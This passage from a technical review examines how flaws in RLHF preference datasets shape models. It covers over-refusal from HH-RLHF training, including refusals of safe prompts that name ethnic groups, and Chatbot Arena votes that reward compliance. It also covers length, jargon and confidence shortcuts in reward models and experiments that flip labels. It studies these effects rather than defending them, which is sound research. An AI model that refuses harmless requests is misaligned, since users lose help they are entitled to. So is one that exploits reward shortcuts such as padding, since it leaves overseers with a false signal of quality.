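| OPT 2.7B | 0.1% | 26.0% | 21.4% | 1.0% | 62.5% | 59.3% |

Adding the harmlessness data raised refusals of unsafe prompts from 1.4% or less to between 44% and 63%. It also raised refusals of safe prompts, which any assistant should answer, from about 0.1% to between 16% and 34%. The models learned something about harmful requests, since they refused unsafe prompts roughly two to three times as often as safe ones. The prompts were designed to provoke mistakes, so the models would probably refuse everyday questions less often.

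Many of these "refusals" were expressions of confusion. When asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia trained on the full dataset apologised, said it didn't understand the question and asked the user to rephrase it, while the version trained only on helpfulness data answered. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the outputs of GPT-2 trained on the full dataset and 0.1% of those of the helpfulness-only version. The audit had found this kind of answer in 44.5% of the preferred conversations. A model that claims not to understand how to build a weapon passes the safety test without having learned to recognise the request as dangerous and say so.

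Matching phrases is a crude way to detect refusals because it counts confusion as refusal and misses refusals in unexpected words. In a second test that didn't depend on such phrases, the researchers gave the models sentence openings from the web and used a classifier to look for toxic text in 25 continuations of each. After training on the full dataset, the chance that a toxic opening led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 54% to 16% for GPT-2, and from 60–65% to 44–49% for the other two models. Training on the data therefore reduced toxic output, though confused apologies would reduce it too.

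### Refusals of safe prompts that name ethnic groups

Cooking, history and holidays are common subjects in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, while slurs and crime are common in the harmlessness part. The identity terms "old", "young" and "American" appear more often in helpfulness prompts. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in harmlessness prompts, because many workers tried to provoke racist replies. A model could therefore learn to treat the name of a group as a sign of danger, even if every label in the dataset is correct.

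To test this, Chehbouni and colleagues took 25 safe prompts about discrimination from XSTest and inserted each of the 50 identity terms, which gave 1,250 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the safe prompts when they named African Americans and 88% when they named Hispanic people. The rate was 20% for "older" and 30% for "young". The prompts ask about nonsensical forms of discrimination, so confusion is sometimes a fair response, but that cannot explain a gap between prompts that differ only in the group they name.

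Removing the pairs with identity terms cut the refusal rate for nearly all of the groups. The filter removed about 6,700 pairs, or 4% of the dataset, so a small part of the data seems to account for much of the effect. However, filtering also made the models less likely to refuse unsafe prompts. On XSTest as a whole, GPT-2's refusal rate was 27.5 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones before filtering, and 26.0 points higher afterwards. It refused less overall but was no better at telling safe requests from unsafe ones. The researchers filtered the dataset to test what caused the refusals, not to produce an improved version.

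### How far the over-refusal results extend

Using older models makes the cause of the refusals easier to identify but the results harder to apply to other models. All three have fewer than 3 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues reported that preference training lowered small models' scores on standard language tests but often raised the scores of their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Their larger reward models were also much more robust to different mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data. Bai and colleagues warned that extrapolating from small models could lead to wrong conclusions. A larger model might learn a more accurate boundary between safe and unsafe requests from the same pairs, so the figures of 16% to 34% may not apply to current systems.

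The experiment also leaves open which feature of the data causes over-refusal, because it compares flawed harmlessness data only with no harmlessness data. Models may apologise too often because so many preferred answers are apologies. They may also associate certain words with danger because those words occur mainly in the harmlessness part. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a version of HH-RLHF with the same prompts and well-written refusals as the chosen answers. If models trained on it still refused safe prompts, poor answers could not be the main cause. It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from imitating the preferred answers and how much from DPO, because the researchers did not report results after SFT alone.

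This matters for the common claim that making a model safer makes it less helpful. Chehbouni and colleagues surveyed 100 prominent papers that cite the HH-RLHF paper and found that half mentioned such a trade-off, often as inevitable. They argue that vague goals and poor data cause part of it. Bai and colleagues had evidence of a real conflict, since reward models trained mainly on one of the two goals did much worse than chance on the other. Both positions can be right. Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict when someone asks for help with a bank robbery, but refusing to explain how to end a contract makes the model less helpful without making anyone safer.

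### Extracting the differences between answers

A manual audit is slow and can find only the problems the auditors think to look for. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that searches for recurring differences between the answers without specifying them in advance. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to compress data into a set of features and reconstruct the data from them. Only a few features can be active for any one example, which encourages each feature to represent a distinct pattern that a person can name.

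The method first converts each answer into a text embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one answer's numbers from the other's. The autoencoder expresses this difference through 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. GPT-5 then reads five pairs in which a feature is strongly active and describes what separates the answers, for example "refuses user's request". A smaller model checks the description against 300 other pairs, and the researchers discard descriptions that don't fit. Finally, for each feature $z_j$, they estimate

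$$P(A \text{ is chosen}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma \ell)$$

where $\ell$ is the difference in length between the answers in words, $\alpha$ is a constant, and $\beta_j$ and $\gamma$ are the strengths of the two effects. From this they calculate how much a feature changes an answer's win rate when length stays the same.

The method separates the preferences a dataset *can* measure from those its annotators express. For example, if both answers to a prompt are confused, no label can show that people prefer a clear refusal. The way developers generate the answers therefore limits what a model can learn from the labels. Annotators for two of the datasets in the study, PRISM and Community Alignment, received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and differ mostly in tone and in whether the model answers at all. For Community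 Alignment, a single model wrote four answers reflecting different values, and these differ much more in content.

The features capture much of what drives people's choices. Across five datasets, they achieved on average 67% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting the preferred answer. On HH-RLHF, however, they achieved only 30%. In Community Alignment, where some annotators had explained their choices, 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the active features, compared with 33% for features picked at random. Movva and colleagues left out prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, so their results concern more subjective conversations.

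Some of these preferences are reasonable in context but could teach a model the wrong lesson. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points. The examples suggest that annotators preferred answers that addressed their question. When a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the preferred answer recommended a tuxedo, while the other put sustainability first and suggested renting or buying second-hand. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. A reward model trained on many such pairs could learn to mark down any mention of the environment, even when a user asks about it.

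In HH-RLHF, similarly, expressing uncertainty or deflecting the question lowered an answer's win rate by 14 points, which could teach a model to sound certain when it should not. This is compatible with the many confused answers that the audit found among the preferred ones, because the audit covered only the harmlessness part of the dataset. Roughly three-quarters of the dataset is about helpfulness, where a direct answer usually wins. Also, when both answers in a pair are evasive, the audit counts a failed answer, but the autoencoder finds no difference in evasiveness to explain the choice.

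### Opposite preferences about refusals

The datasets differ sharply in whether people prefer refusals. The table shows the relevant features that Movva and colleagues found in five of them. PKU-SafeRLHF is a safety dataset from Peking University.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | refuses the user's request | −31 points | 16% |
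| HH-RLHF | engages with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing | −14 points | 9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | fulfils a harmful request instead of refusing | −34 points | 27% |
| Tulu 3 mixture | fulfils requests that violate content guidelines instead of refusing | +10 points | 15% |
| PRISM | gives an informative answer instead of refusing or briefly acknowledging | +44 points | 23% |

Not all of these results contradict each other. PRISM participants asked about subjects such as abortion and religion and disliked models that avoided legitimate questions, but a model could satisfy them and still refuse to help with a crime. The conflict between Chatbot Arena and the two safety datasets is more direct. In the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, one model typically declined to write sexual or otherwise disturbing material, and voters almost always chose the other model, which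 wrote it. Answers that avoided sexual content lost 14 points, and the effect remained when the researchers removed every pair with an explicit refusal. Voters therefore seem to have wanted the content itself, not merely to have disliked refusals.

An Arena vote for such an answer can accurately record what the visitor wanted. But visitors came to compare models, and nobody asked them to judge what a model should do for the public, so the vote becomes a problem when a developer treats it as a safety label. Many developers also combine several preference datasets, and standard training cannot represent disagreements between them. When two datasets disagree, the model may learn the preference of the larger one, some average of the two, or a rule based on the kinds of prompts each contains.

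### Reversing 1,000 Chatbot Arena labels

To measure how much these votes matter, Movva and colleagues trained a reward model with 3 billion parameters on Arena data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that measures how often reward models pick the right answer. On the safety questions, the model was right 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. It had learned to prefer unsafe answers, which fits the fall in safety scores that other researchers saw in chat models trained on Arena votes.

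The researchers then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. After 1,000 swaps, safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, while scores for other abilities, including mathematics and instruction-following, stayed within the margin of error. The effect was large for so few swaps, since the two Arena releases that supplied the data contained roughly 100,000 and 140,000 comparisons. Google's repair of almost 4,000 HH-RLHF records had raised reward accuracy by only about half a point. One likely reason for the difference is that HH-RLHF had many kinds of faulty labels, while the Arena swaps all changed the preference about refusal in the same direction, and the benchmark tested that behaviour.

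The swaps also changed the Arena ranking of models. When the researchers recalculated it with the reversed votes, 16 of 30 models gained or lost at least 50 Elo points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro, while Llama 4 Maverick fell five places.

The paper says the relabelled data makes models "much safer", but the experiment tested only a reward model, which still chose the wrong answer to more than half of the safety questions. The researchers didn't train a chat model using this reward model or report a separate test of whether it had begun to favour refusing harmless requests. That is a real risk, because the strongest examples of the feature include requests that are crude rather than dangerous, such as a cartoon script about a character's indigestion.

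Swapping labels also cannot improve the answers. In one swapped example, the new chosen answer would be a one-sentence apology and refusal. That is better than the other model's sexual story about an animal, so the new label is defensible as a comparison. But a developer who used the pair for SFT or DPO would still be training the model to refuse without giving the user an explanation or a safer alternative.

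## Length and style as shortcuts in preference data

If annotators choose the longer answer in 60% of a dataset's pairs, a program that always picks the longer answer will predict 60% of the labels correctly. A reward model can rely on the same pattern. Length is much easier to detect than a false statement, and it predicts labels on every subject.

Training can then push length far beyond the skew in the labels. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% preference corresponds to a reward gap of $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. Since the ideal model's probabilities scale with $e^{r/\beta}$, a gap of that size at $\beta = 0.1$ multiplies the odds of the longer answer against the shorter one by

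$$e^{0.405/0.1} = 1.5^{10} \approx 58$$

Before training, a model might write the longer of two otherwise equal answers half the time. A model that fully optimised the training objective would write it 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of that, but it can still make the model strongly favour longer answers even when annotators favour them only mildly.

### How strongly the data favour length

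Most of the datasets lean towards longer answers, though often only slightly. The chosen answer is the longer one in 56% of UltraFeedback pairs, according to *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026). *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found a consistent but modest difference in the same direction in HH-RLHF. The skew is larger when the lengths clearly differ. *BA-DPO* (2026) found that one answer had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other in 59% of MultiPref judgments, and that the longer answer won 73% of those.

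Even a modest skew in length can produce a reward model that depends heavily on length. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and used it to score 4,000 answers from an SFT model. The scores rose strongly with answer length.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) provides the best-known early evidence that this affects chat models. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to questions, and Stack uses votes from the Stack Exchange forums. RLCD contains model-written answers, with the rejected ones produced by instructing the model to be unhelpful, for example. To find how much of the reward gain did not come from longer answers, the researchers grouped answers of similar length and measured how much the reward rose within each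 group.

They also replaced the reward model with a formula that gave the highest reward to answers of a set length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset. LLM judges then compared the resulting answers with those from the SFT model.

| Dataset | Pairs in which the longer answer is chosen | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate with learned reward | Win rate with length-only reward |
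|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The LLM judges may themselves have favoured long answers, but that cannot explain all of the gains. On WebGPT, Singhal and colleagues also sampled eight answers from the SFT model and picked the longest. These averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the model trained on length alone averaged only 118 tokens and won 56%, so the training had evidently changed more than length. They suggest that the penalty for drifting from the SFT model discouraged repetition, so the model had to become more descriptive to write more. The gains may therefore have been partly real, but the learned reward models added little to them beyond what a word count could have.

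### What a skew can and cannot show

A skew in the data shows only that a reward model could learn a shortcut. Longer answers may win because they contain more useful information, in which case a reward model that favours them is partly right. A dataset with no overall skew could still favour long answers on some subjects and short ones on others.

Selecting data can also create a skew that the original labels did not have. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examined a pool of about 155,000 pairs in which people had chosen the shorter answer 40.3% of the time. It used TracIn, which estimates how much each training example influences a model, to select the most valuable 10%. The shorter answer was preferred in 80.6% of these pairs, compared with 39.9% in a random selection of the same size. Training on the selected pairs could therefore teach a model to favour shorter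 answers rather than longer ones.

Test sets have skews too. *UNMASK* (2026) ran an automatic search, without specifying features in advance, for surface features that separate chosen from rejected answers in RewardBench 2. In the part of the benchmark that tests whether an answer stays on topic, nine of the ten strongest features concerned things like length and formatting, not particular words. The search found no reliable feature in the part that tests precise instruction-following. A reward model could therefore gain accuracy on some parts of a benchmark by using the same shortcut it learned in training.

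### Separating wanted from unwanted features

Regression can compare the effect of a surface feature with the effect of the qualities a developer wants. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, had GPT-4 Turbo label the answers in HH-RLHF for 19 features. Helpfulness and harmlessness were the targets. The other 17, including eloquence and positive tone, were "spoilers" that a reward model might learn by accident. The researchers then estimated

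$$r(t) = \alpha_i + \sum_{\tau} \beta_\tau\, t(\tau) + \varepsilon$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward of answer $t$, and $\alpha_i$ is a constant for each pair, which accounts for the shared prompt. The term $t(\tau)$ is 1 if the answer has feature $\tau$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The coefficient $\beta_\tau$ is the *feature imprint*, the number of points by which the feature raises the reward when the other labelled features stay the same.

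One study compared two small open reward models, one of which was trained on the other's data plus HH-RLHF. The imprint of harmlessness was −0.85 without HH-RLHF and +2.09 with it, on a scale from roughly −8 to +6. The imprint of eloquence was 1.40 without HH-RLHF and 0.81 with it. This is one of the more encouraging results for the dataset, since the reward model learned an intended value and relied less on eloquence.

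Some sensitivity to tone remained. The researchers had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning, and reward accuracy fell from 74% to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by about 13% when the chosen answer became less positive and by 12% when the rejected one became more positive.

Regression can only account for features that were labelled. If eloquent answers are also better organised, and nobody labelled organisation, the estimated effect of eloquence will include the effect of organisation. The labels were also coarse. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the answers in 73% of pairs, and some labels changed when a different model did the labelling.

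### Editing one feature at a time

The most direct test is to change one feature of an answer and see whether the reward changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, did this for five features:

- length, by adding words without adding substance
- structure, such as numbered or bulleted lists
- jargon, meaning technical terms the question doesn't call for
- sycophancy, here an agreeable tone that echoes the user
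- vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones.

Asking a language model to lengthen an answer may also change its tone or grammar. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add a feature such as length or jargon and then to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that both answers carried traces of rewriting. For one question about exercise, the plain version says that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the version with jargon refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis".

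The researchers made 100 pairs per feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. Paid participants judged the pairs for four features, and the researchers judged those for vagueness, because the questions required knowledge of language-processing research. They then tested four open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. All four had trained on the Skywork collection, which combines several preference datasets, including HelpSteer2.

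Averaged over the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. They scored the longer version higher 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. They scored the version with more jargon higher 47.5% of the time, while people preferred it 20.9% of the time. The reward models and the human majority disagreed on more than half of the jargon pairs. Unrelated choices with the same overall rates would have led to disagreement on about 49% of pairs, so these reward models did no better than chance at predicting people's preferences about unnecessary jargon.

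On structure, however, the reward models mostly agreed with people. They chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, people chose it about as often, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of pairs. A strong preference for a surface feature is therefore not always a mistake. The LLM judges in the study (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also differed from people, most of all on length and vagueness.

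The human verdicts are an unreliable standard for some features. Based on the published agreement scores, all three participants agreed on only about 16% of the length pairs that had a majority verdict, compared with about 57% of the vagueness pairs. Some of the reward models' apparent errors on length may therefore come from pairs on which three other people would have voted differently.

To find out where the preferences came from, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the training data. When only one answer was structured, it was chosen in 65.5% of cases. When only one contained jargon, it was chosen in 54.4%. They argue that reward models amplify small skews like these. On the edited pairs, the presence of a feature correlated at +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's, averaged across the five features.

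That explanation fits structure, where a 65.5% skew in the data became an 89.5% preference, better than it fits jargon. The reward models chose jargon slightly less often than the training labels had, and the gap between the models and people arose because people strongly disliked jargon in the edited pairs. In ordinary data, technical terms often accompany expertise, so annotators may accept them. Once the edit removes that connection, people can see that the jargon adds nothing, but the reward models still score it as if it might add something.

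### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some have curated their data to remove it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 ranking, to see whether this had worked. They used grade-school mathematics problems, because a solution can be lengthened without making it less correct. Each problem had a correct solution of about 171 words, an incorrect one of about 184, and a padded correct one of about 477. A reward model without length bias should prefer the padded and unpadded correct solutions to the incorrect one equally often.

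None of the five models met this standard. The oldest scored at chance on solutions of ordinary length but did much better when the correct one was padded. Padding the correct solution made several newer models more likely to prefer the short, wrong one, apparently because efforts to remove the bias toward long answers had created a bias against them.

The newer models also penalised expressions of doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. All five preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge. This matches the preference for certainty that Movva and colleagues found in the HH-RLHF labels.

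A less obvious bias concerns the writing style of particular models. Fein and colleagues measured how predictable each of 4,800 answers from part of the Tulu 3 mixture was to ten Llama, Gemma and Qwen models. An answer that is much more predictable to one model than to the others resembles that model's own writing. The researchers argue that if reward models measured only quality, this resemblance should not affect the score.

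The correlation was weak, averaging about 0.1 in either direction, which would account for about 1% of the variation in how answers ranked. For individual language models it reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4% to 16% of the variation. The same model families wrote many of the answers in Chatbot Arena and other open datasets, so a reward model could have learned to recognise them. However, this is only a correlation, and if some models write better answers than others, a higher reward for their style may partly be a reward for quality.

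### Citations as a sign of quality

Citations are harder to classify as a shortcut because accurate ones are useful. But annotators often seem to reward citations without checking them, as with the broken links in HH-RLHF and the apparently invented references in HelpSteer2.

Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed pairs of answers to scientific questions, using 12,249 researchers' comparisons from the SciArena dataset and 169 from ResearchQA. They also had four open language models judge the same pairs. Their regression included answer length, the amount of unique content and several measures of citation. Each effect is the change in win rate associated with a difference of one standard deviation in that feature.

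In SciArena, people slightly preferred answers with more varied sources (+1.8 percentage points) but disliked answers with more citations (−3.5). The LLM judges favoured variety more strongly, by 5 to 8 points, and their responses to more citations ranged from no clear effect to −12.8 points. In ResearchQA, people penalised answers by 10.1 points when the in-text citations did not match the reference list. The LLM judges did not penalise this error in the same way, although they could have found it without opening any source.

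The researchers then altered the reference lists of ResearchQA answers and left the text unchanged. Giving the references wrong years or scrambling the words in their titles made all four judges 6 to 20 points less likely to prefer the answer. Attaching the wrong web address to each title lowered preference by only 2 to 4 points. For every judge, a plausible but wrong past year lowered preference more than an impossible future one. The judges reacted to the references, but a judge that checked their validity should have penalised future years most.

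### When longer answers are better

In the same study, the human preference for length was close to zero in SciArena but +21.4 points in ResearchQA. The ResearchQA figure comes from only 169 pairs, all comparing the same two models, so the preference for length may partly be a preference for one model's answers. Still, there is no obvious reason the right effect of length should be zero everywhere. Detail was also the most common source of disagreement among HelpSteer2 and MultiPref annotators, which suggests that people want different amounts of it.

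Training can also make answers longer for good reasons. In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026), models trained on curated examples of desirable behaviour wrote about 340 words per answer, against 152 for the baseline. The researchers say the extra length may partly be the intended improvement, since the examples were meant to teach fuller answers, but they could not rule out that their evaluation also rewarded verbosity.

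By contrast, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but no better on the measures that matter for patient safety. The value of length therefore has to be tested for each use, and a correlation is not enough to establish it. Comparing an answer with an edited version can establish it, but only for that kind of edit. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked GPT-4o to make answers longer without changing anything else, so their participants were rejecting padding. The same participants might have welcomed a longer answer that added a useful example.

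### Correcting for length and style

The simplest correction to the data is length balancing, in which a developer discards pairs until the longer answer is preferred as often as the shorter one at every size of length difference. Singhal and colleagues tried this on their three datasets. On Stack, reward accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but PPO then produced a model that wrote shorter answers than before training and beat the ordinary PPO model in 57% of comparisons. On WebGPT, accuracy fell to 53%, barely better than chance. On RLCD, the reward model still depended on length almost as much as before, perhaps because other features distinguished the longer answers.

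The fall in accuracy does not necessarily mean the reward models became worse. If the test pairs kept their original skew, a reward model that stopped using length would score lower even if its judgment had improved. Balancing also leaves less training data.

Another approach corrects the reward model's score instead of the data. A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount per character. A more flexible version uses regression to estimate the typical reward at each length, then subtracts it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, compared both with their own method, which finds neurons that track length, bold text and other surface features and sets their activity to a typical value.

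They tested the reward models on RM-Bench, which varies the style of correct and incorrect answers. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs. *SteerRM* (2026) notes that many reward models score close to chance on the hard pairs. The researchers also used each reward model to label new answers to the UltraFeedback prompts, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the labels with DPO, and tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval. AlpacaEval reports a raw win rate and a *length-controlled* one, which estimates how often the model would win if both answers had the same length. The table shows the results for one 7-billion-parameter reward model.

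| Correction | Accuracy, easy pairs | Accuracy, hard pairs | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 37.8% | 49.7% | 2,368 |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 44.0% | 46.9% | 1,881 |
| Regression on length | 59.6% | 80.1% | 43.1% | 47.1% | 1,929 |
| Fixing neurons | 89.0% | 49.0% | 39.5% | 51.2% | 2,345 |

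The regression reversed the reward model's style preference from elaborate answers to plain ones, and overall accuracy stayed at about 71%. The length penalty raised the chat model's length-controlled win rate by 6 points and lowered its raw win rate by 3, on the same answers. The length-controlled rate excludes any advantage that comes with length, while the raw rate counts all of it. If some of the deleted text was useful and some was padding, the true effect lies between the two. Fixing neurons raised both win rates a little but barely changed answer length or accuracy on hard pairs.

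Developers can also change the training method. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) proposes a version of DPO that counters the method's built-in sensitivity to length by giving less weight to the extra tokens of long answers. This version shortened answers by 10% to 40% while improving performance. Telling an LLM judge to disregard length seems to achieve little. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, at least 97% of the verdicts stayed the same.

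Counterfactual training data can correct these biases in a more targeted way. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither answer had a given feature and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained the reward models further on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature. The models' disagreement with people fell by about 23 percentage points for vagueness and 17 for jargon, with almost no loss on the general benchmark RewardBench. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error.

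For structure, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. That change is also within the margin of error, but it is consistent with the design. If a feature appears only in rejected answers, the reward model learns to penalise it rather than ignore it. People had liked structured answers, so there was no bias to remove. *RewardExplainer* (2026) also adds suspected biases only to rejected answers. Developers could teach neutrality more directly by adding the feature equally often to chosen answers. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, by Kim, Oh and Lee, likewise generates pairs that separate content quality from verbosity.

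Fein and colleagues reduce length bias without retraining the reward model. They find the average difference between the model's internal activity on padded and concise solutions, and remove that component whenever the model scores an answer. In the oldest of their reward models, the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07. When the corrected models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. The method did not work for the bias toward agreeing with the user, which seems too closely tied to useful signals to remove this way, and the researchers expect the same difficulty with the bias toward familiar writing styles.

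### Bias substitution

Most of these corrections target one feature. Several of the same researchers argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, May 2026) that this can shift the problem to another feature, because surface features tend to occur together. Hedging takes extra words, for example, so a penalty on length also discourages a model from expressing doubt. If the reward model already favours confident answers, nothing then counteracts that preference.

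They tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts with a reinforcement learning method similar to PPO. The reward was a leading reward model's score minus a penalty for every 100 tokens, and they varied the size of the penalty. The table compares results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty, each averaged over four runs. The last row measures how well the model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

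| Measure | No length penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions | 56% | 41% |
| Separation of right from wrong answers by confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor TriviaQA accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage. How it did so is less clear, because confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, and a model pushed to be brief might also lose accuracy by leaving out reasoning or giving incomplete answers. The penalty had no significant effect on how often the model gave in to a user who disagreed. The experiment used only one small model and one reward model.

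Researchers usually check a correction to a reward model by scoring a fixed set of answers before and after it. But training leads the chat model to write new answers, and the corrected reward may behave differently on those. Lamparth and colleagues prove that scores on a fixed set cannot always detect this. They construct four cases in which the reward model, the correction and every test score are identical, and only the starting chat model differs. The correction succeeds in the first case, succeeds with a side effect in the second, shifts the bias to a different feature in the third, and overcorrects in the fourth. The proof does not show how common such cases are.

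They also found the gap in practice when they re-examined the regression on length across five reward models. Pooled across all AlpacaEval prompts, the regression cut the average correlation between length and reward from 0.32 to 0.04. But a chat model learns from comparisons between answers to the *same* prompt. Within prompts, the four newer reward models now tended to score shorter answers higher, and for three of these the dependence on length was stronger than before the correction.

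The researchers recommend testing for substitution by using the corrected reward to train a model or select its answers, with at least two starting models, and then reporting changes in length, confidence and agreement with the user as well as accuracy. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, including their own earlier method. Twelve showed that the resulting chat models improved without getting worse in any setting, but none of the 30 measured enough other features to rule out a new bias.

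## Experiments that add or remove wrong labels

An audit can estimate how many labels are wrong, but not how much they affect the trained model. To measure this, some researchers swap the chosen and rejected answers in part of a dataset and see how much worse the model becomes. Others remove or correct suspect labels and see whether the model improves.

### How random flips weaken the signal

Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability $q$, and a researcher then flips a random share $p$ of all labels. A label for A can now be an unflipped choice of A or a flipped choice of B, so the observed rate is

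$$(1-p)\,q + p\,(1-q) = p + (1-2p)\,q$$

With $q = 80\%$ and $p = 30\%$, the observed rate is $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.8 = 62\%$. Answer A still wins more often than B, as it does for any $p$ below one half.

However, flipping labels shrinks the reward gap. In the Bradley-Terry model, an 80% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.39 and a 62% preference to a gap of 0.49. A reward model fitted to the flipped data would still rank the answers correctly but give them much closer scores, so it would provide a weaker signal for training a chat model.

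The ranking also becomes harder to learn. The observed rate is now 12 points above 50% instead of 30, and sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of pairs. If a fraction $p$ of labels is flipped, detecting the smaller difference with the same confidence takes about $1/(1-2p)^2$ times as many pairs, which is 1.6 times as many with 10% flips and just over six times as many with 30%. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) proves a bound with the same scaling for a simplified class of models. The error of its noise-corrected version of DPO is at most proportional to $\frac{1}{1-2p}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of pairs.

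Collecting more data does not correct errors that consistently favour one kind of answer. If 5% of pairs contain an answer with invented references, and annotators mislabel 80% of those pairs but no others, only 4% of all labels are wrong. But within the affected pairs, these errors reduce a true preference of 80% for the honest answer to $0.8 - 0.6 \times 0.8 = 32\%$. The reward model learns to score answers with invented references higher, and more pairs from the same annotators reinforce this. Experiments that flip labels at random therefore test a less dangerous kind of error.

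### Reward models trained on flipped labels

Shen and colleagues, in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, made the first systematic comparison of how well preference datasets withstand flipped labels. They trained reward models of four sizes and types on each of four datasets, with and without flipped labels. The table shows how much of its accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of the labels flipped.

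| Dataset | OPT 350M | TinyLlama 1B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 88.6% | 90.1% | 78.9% | 92.7% |
| UltraFeedback | 95.0% | 95.4% | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Chatbot Arena | 94.9% | 95.4% | 94.6% | 92.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 92.6% | 94.4% | 84.9% | 90.7% |

The researchers conclude that all four datasets tolerate noise well, with little effect on accuracy until 30% to 40% of labels are wrong. This overstates HH-RLHF's tolerance, because guessing gets half of the pairs right. If Llama 2 7B started at 70% accuracy, keeping 78.9% of that would leave it at about 55%, losing three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. On UltraFeedback, the same starting accuracy would fall to about 65%, losing about a quarter of that advantage. The chat version of Llama 2 did much better on HH-RLHF, but Meta had already trained it on part of that dataset.

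Accuracy measures only which answer scores higher, so it can miss a loss of confidence. As the share of flipped labels rose, the probabilities that the reward models gave to the better answer moved towards 50%, as the formula predicts. They moved faster for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena than for the other two datasets. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more wrong labels to begin with. The effects of natural errors and added flips multiply, so with 16% natural errors and 30% flips, $0.68 \times 0.4 \approx 27\%$ of the original signal remains.

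The same study contains evidence for another explanation. The two answers in an HH-RLHF pair are usually much more alike than those in an UltraFeedback pair, so the true reward gap may be small even when the label is right. Confidence can also fall rapidly without a large drop in accuracy, as it did in the reward models trained on Chatbot Arena, which kept 92% to 95% of their accuracy.

Flipping 30% of the UltraFeedback labels improved one measure, calibration error, which fell from 0.183 to 0.086. Calibration error is the mismatch between a model's predicted probabilities and how often it is right, and the original reward model had been overconfident. But low calibration error doesn't make a model useful, because a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% has no calibration error and can't tell which response is better.

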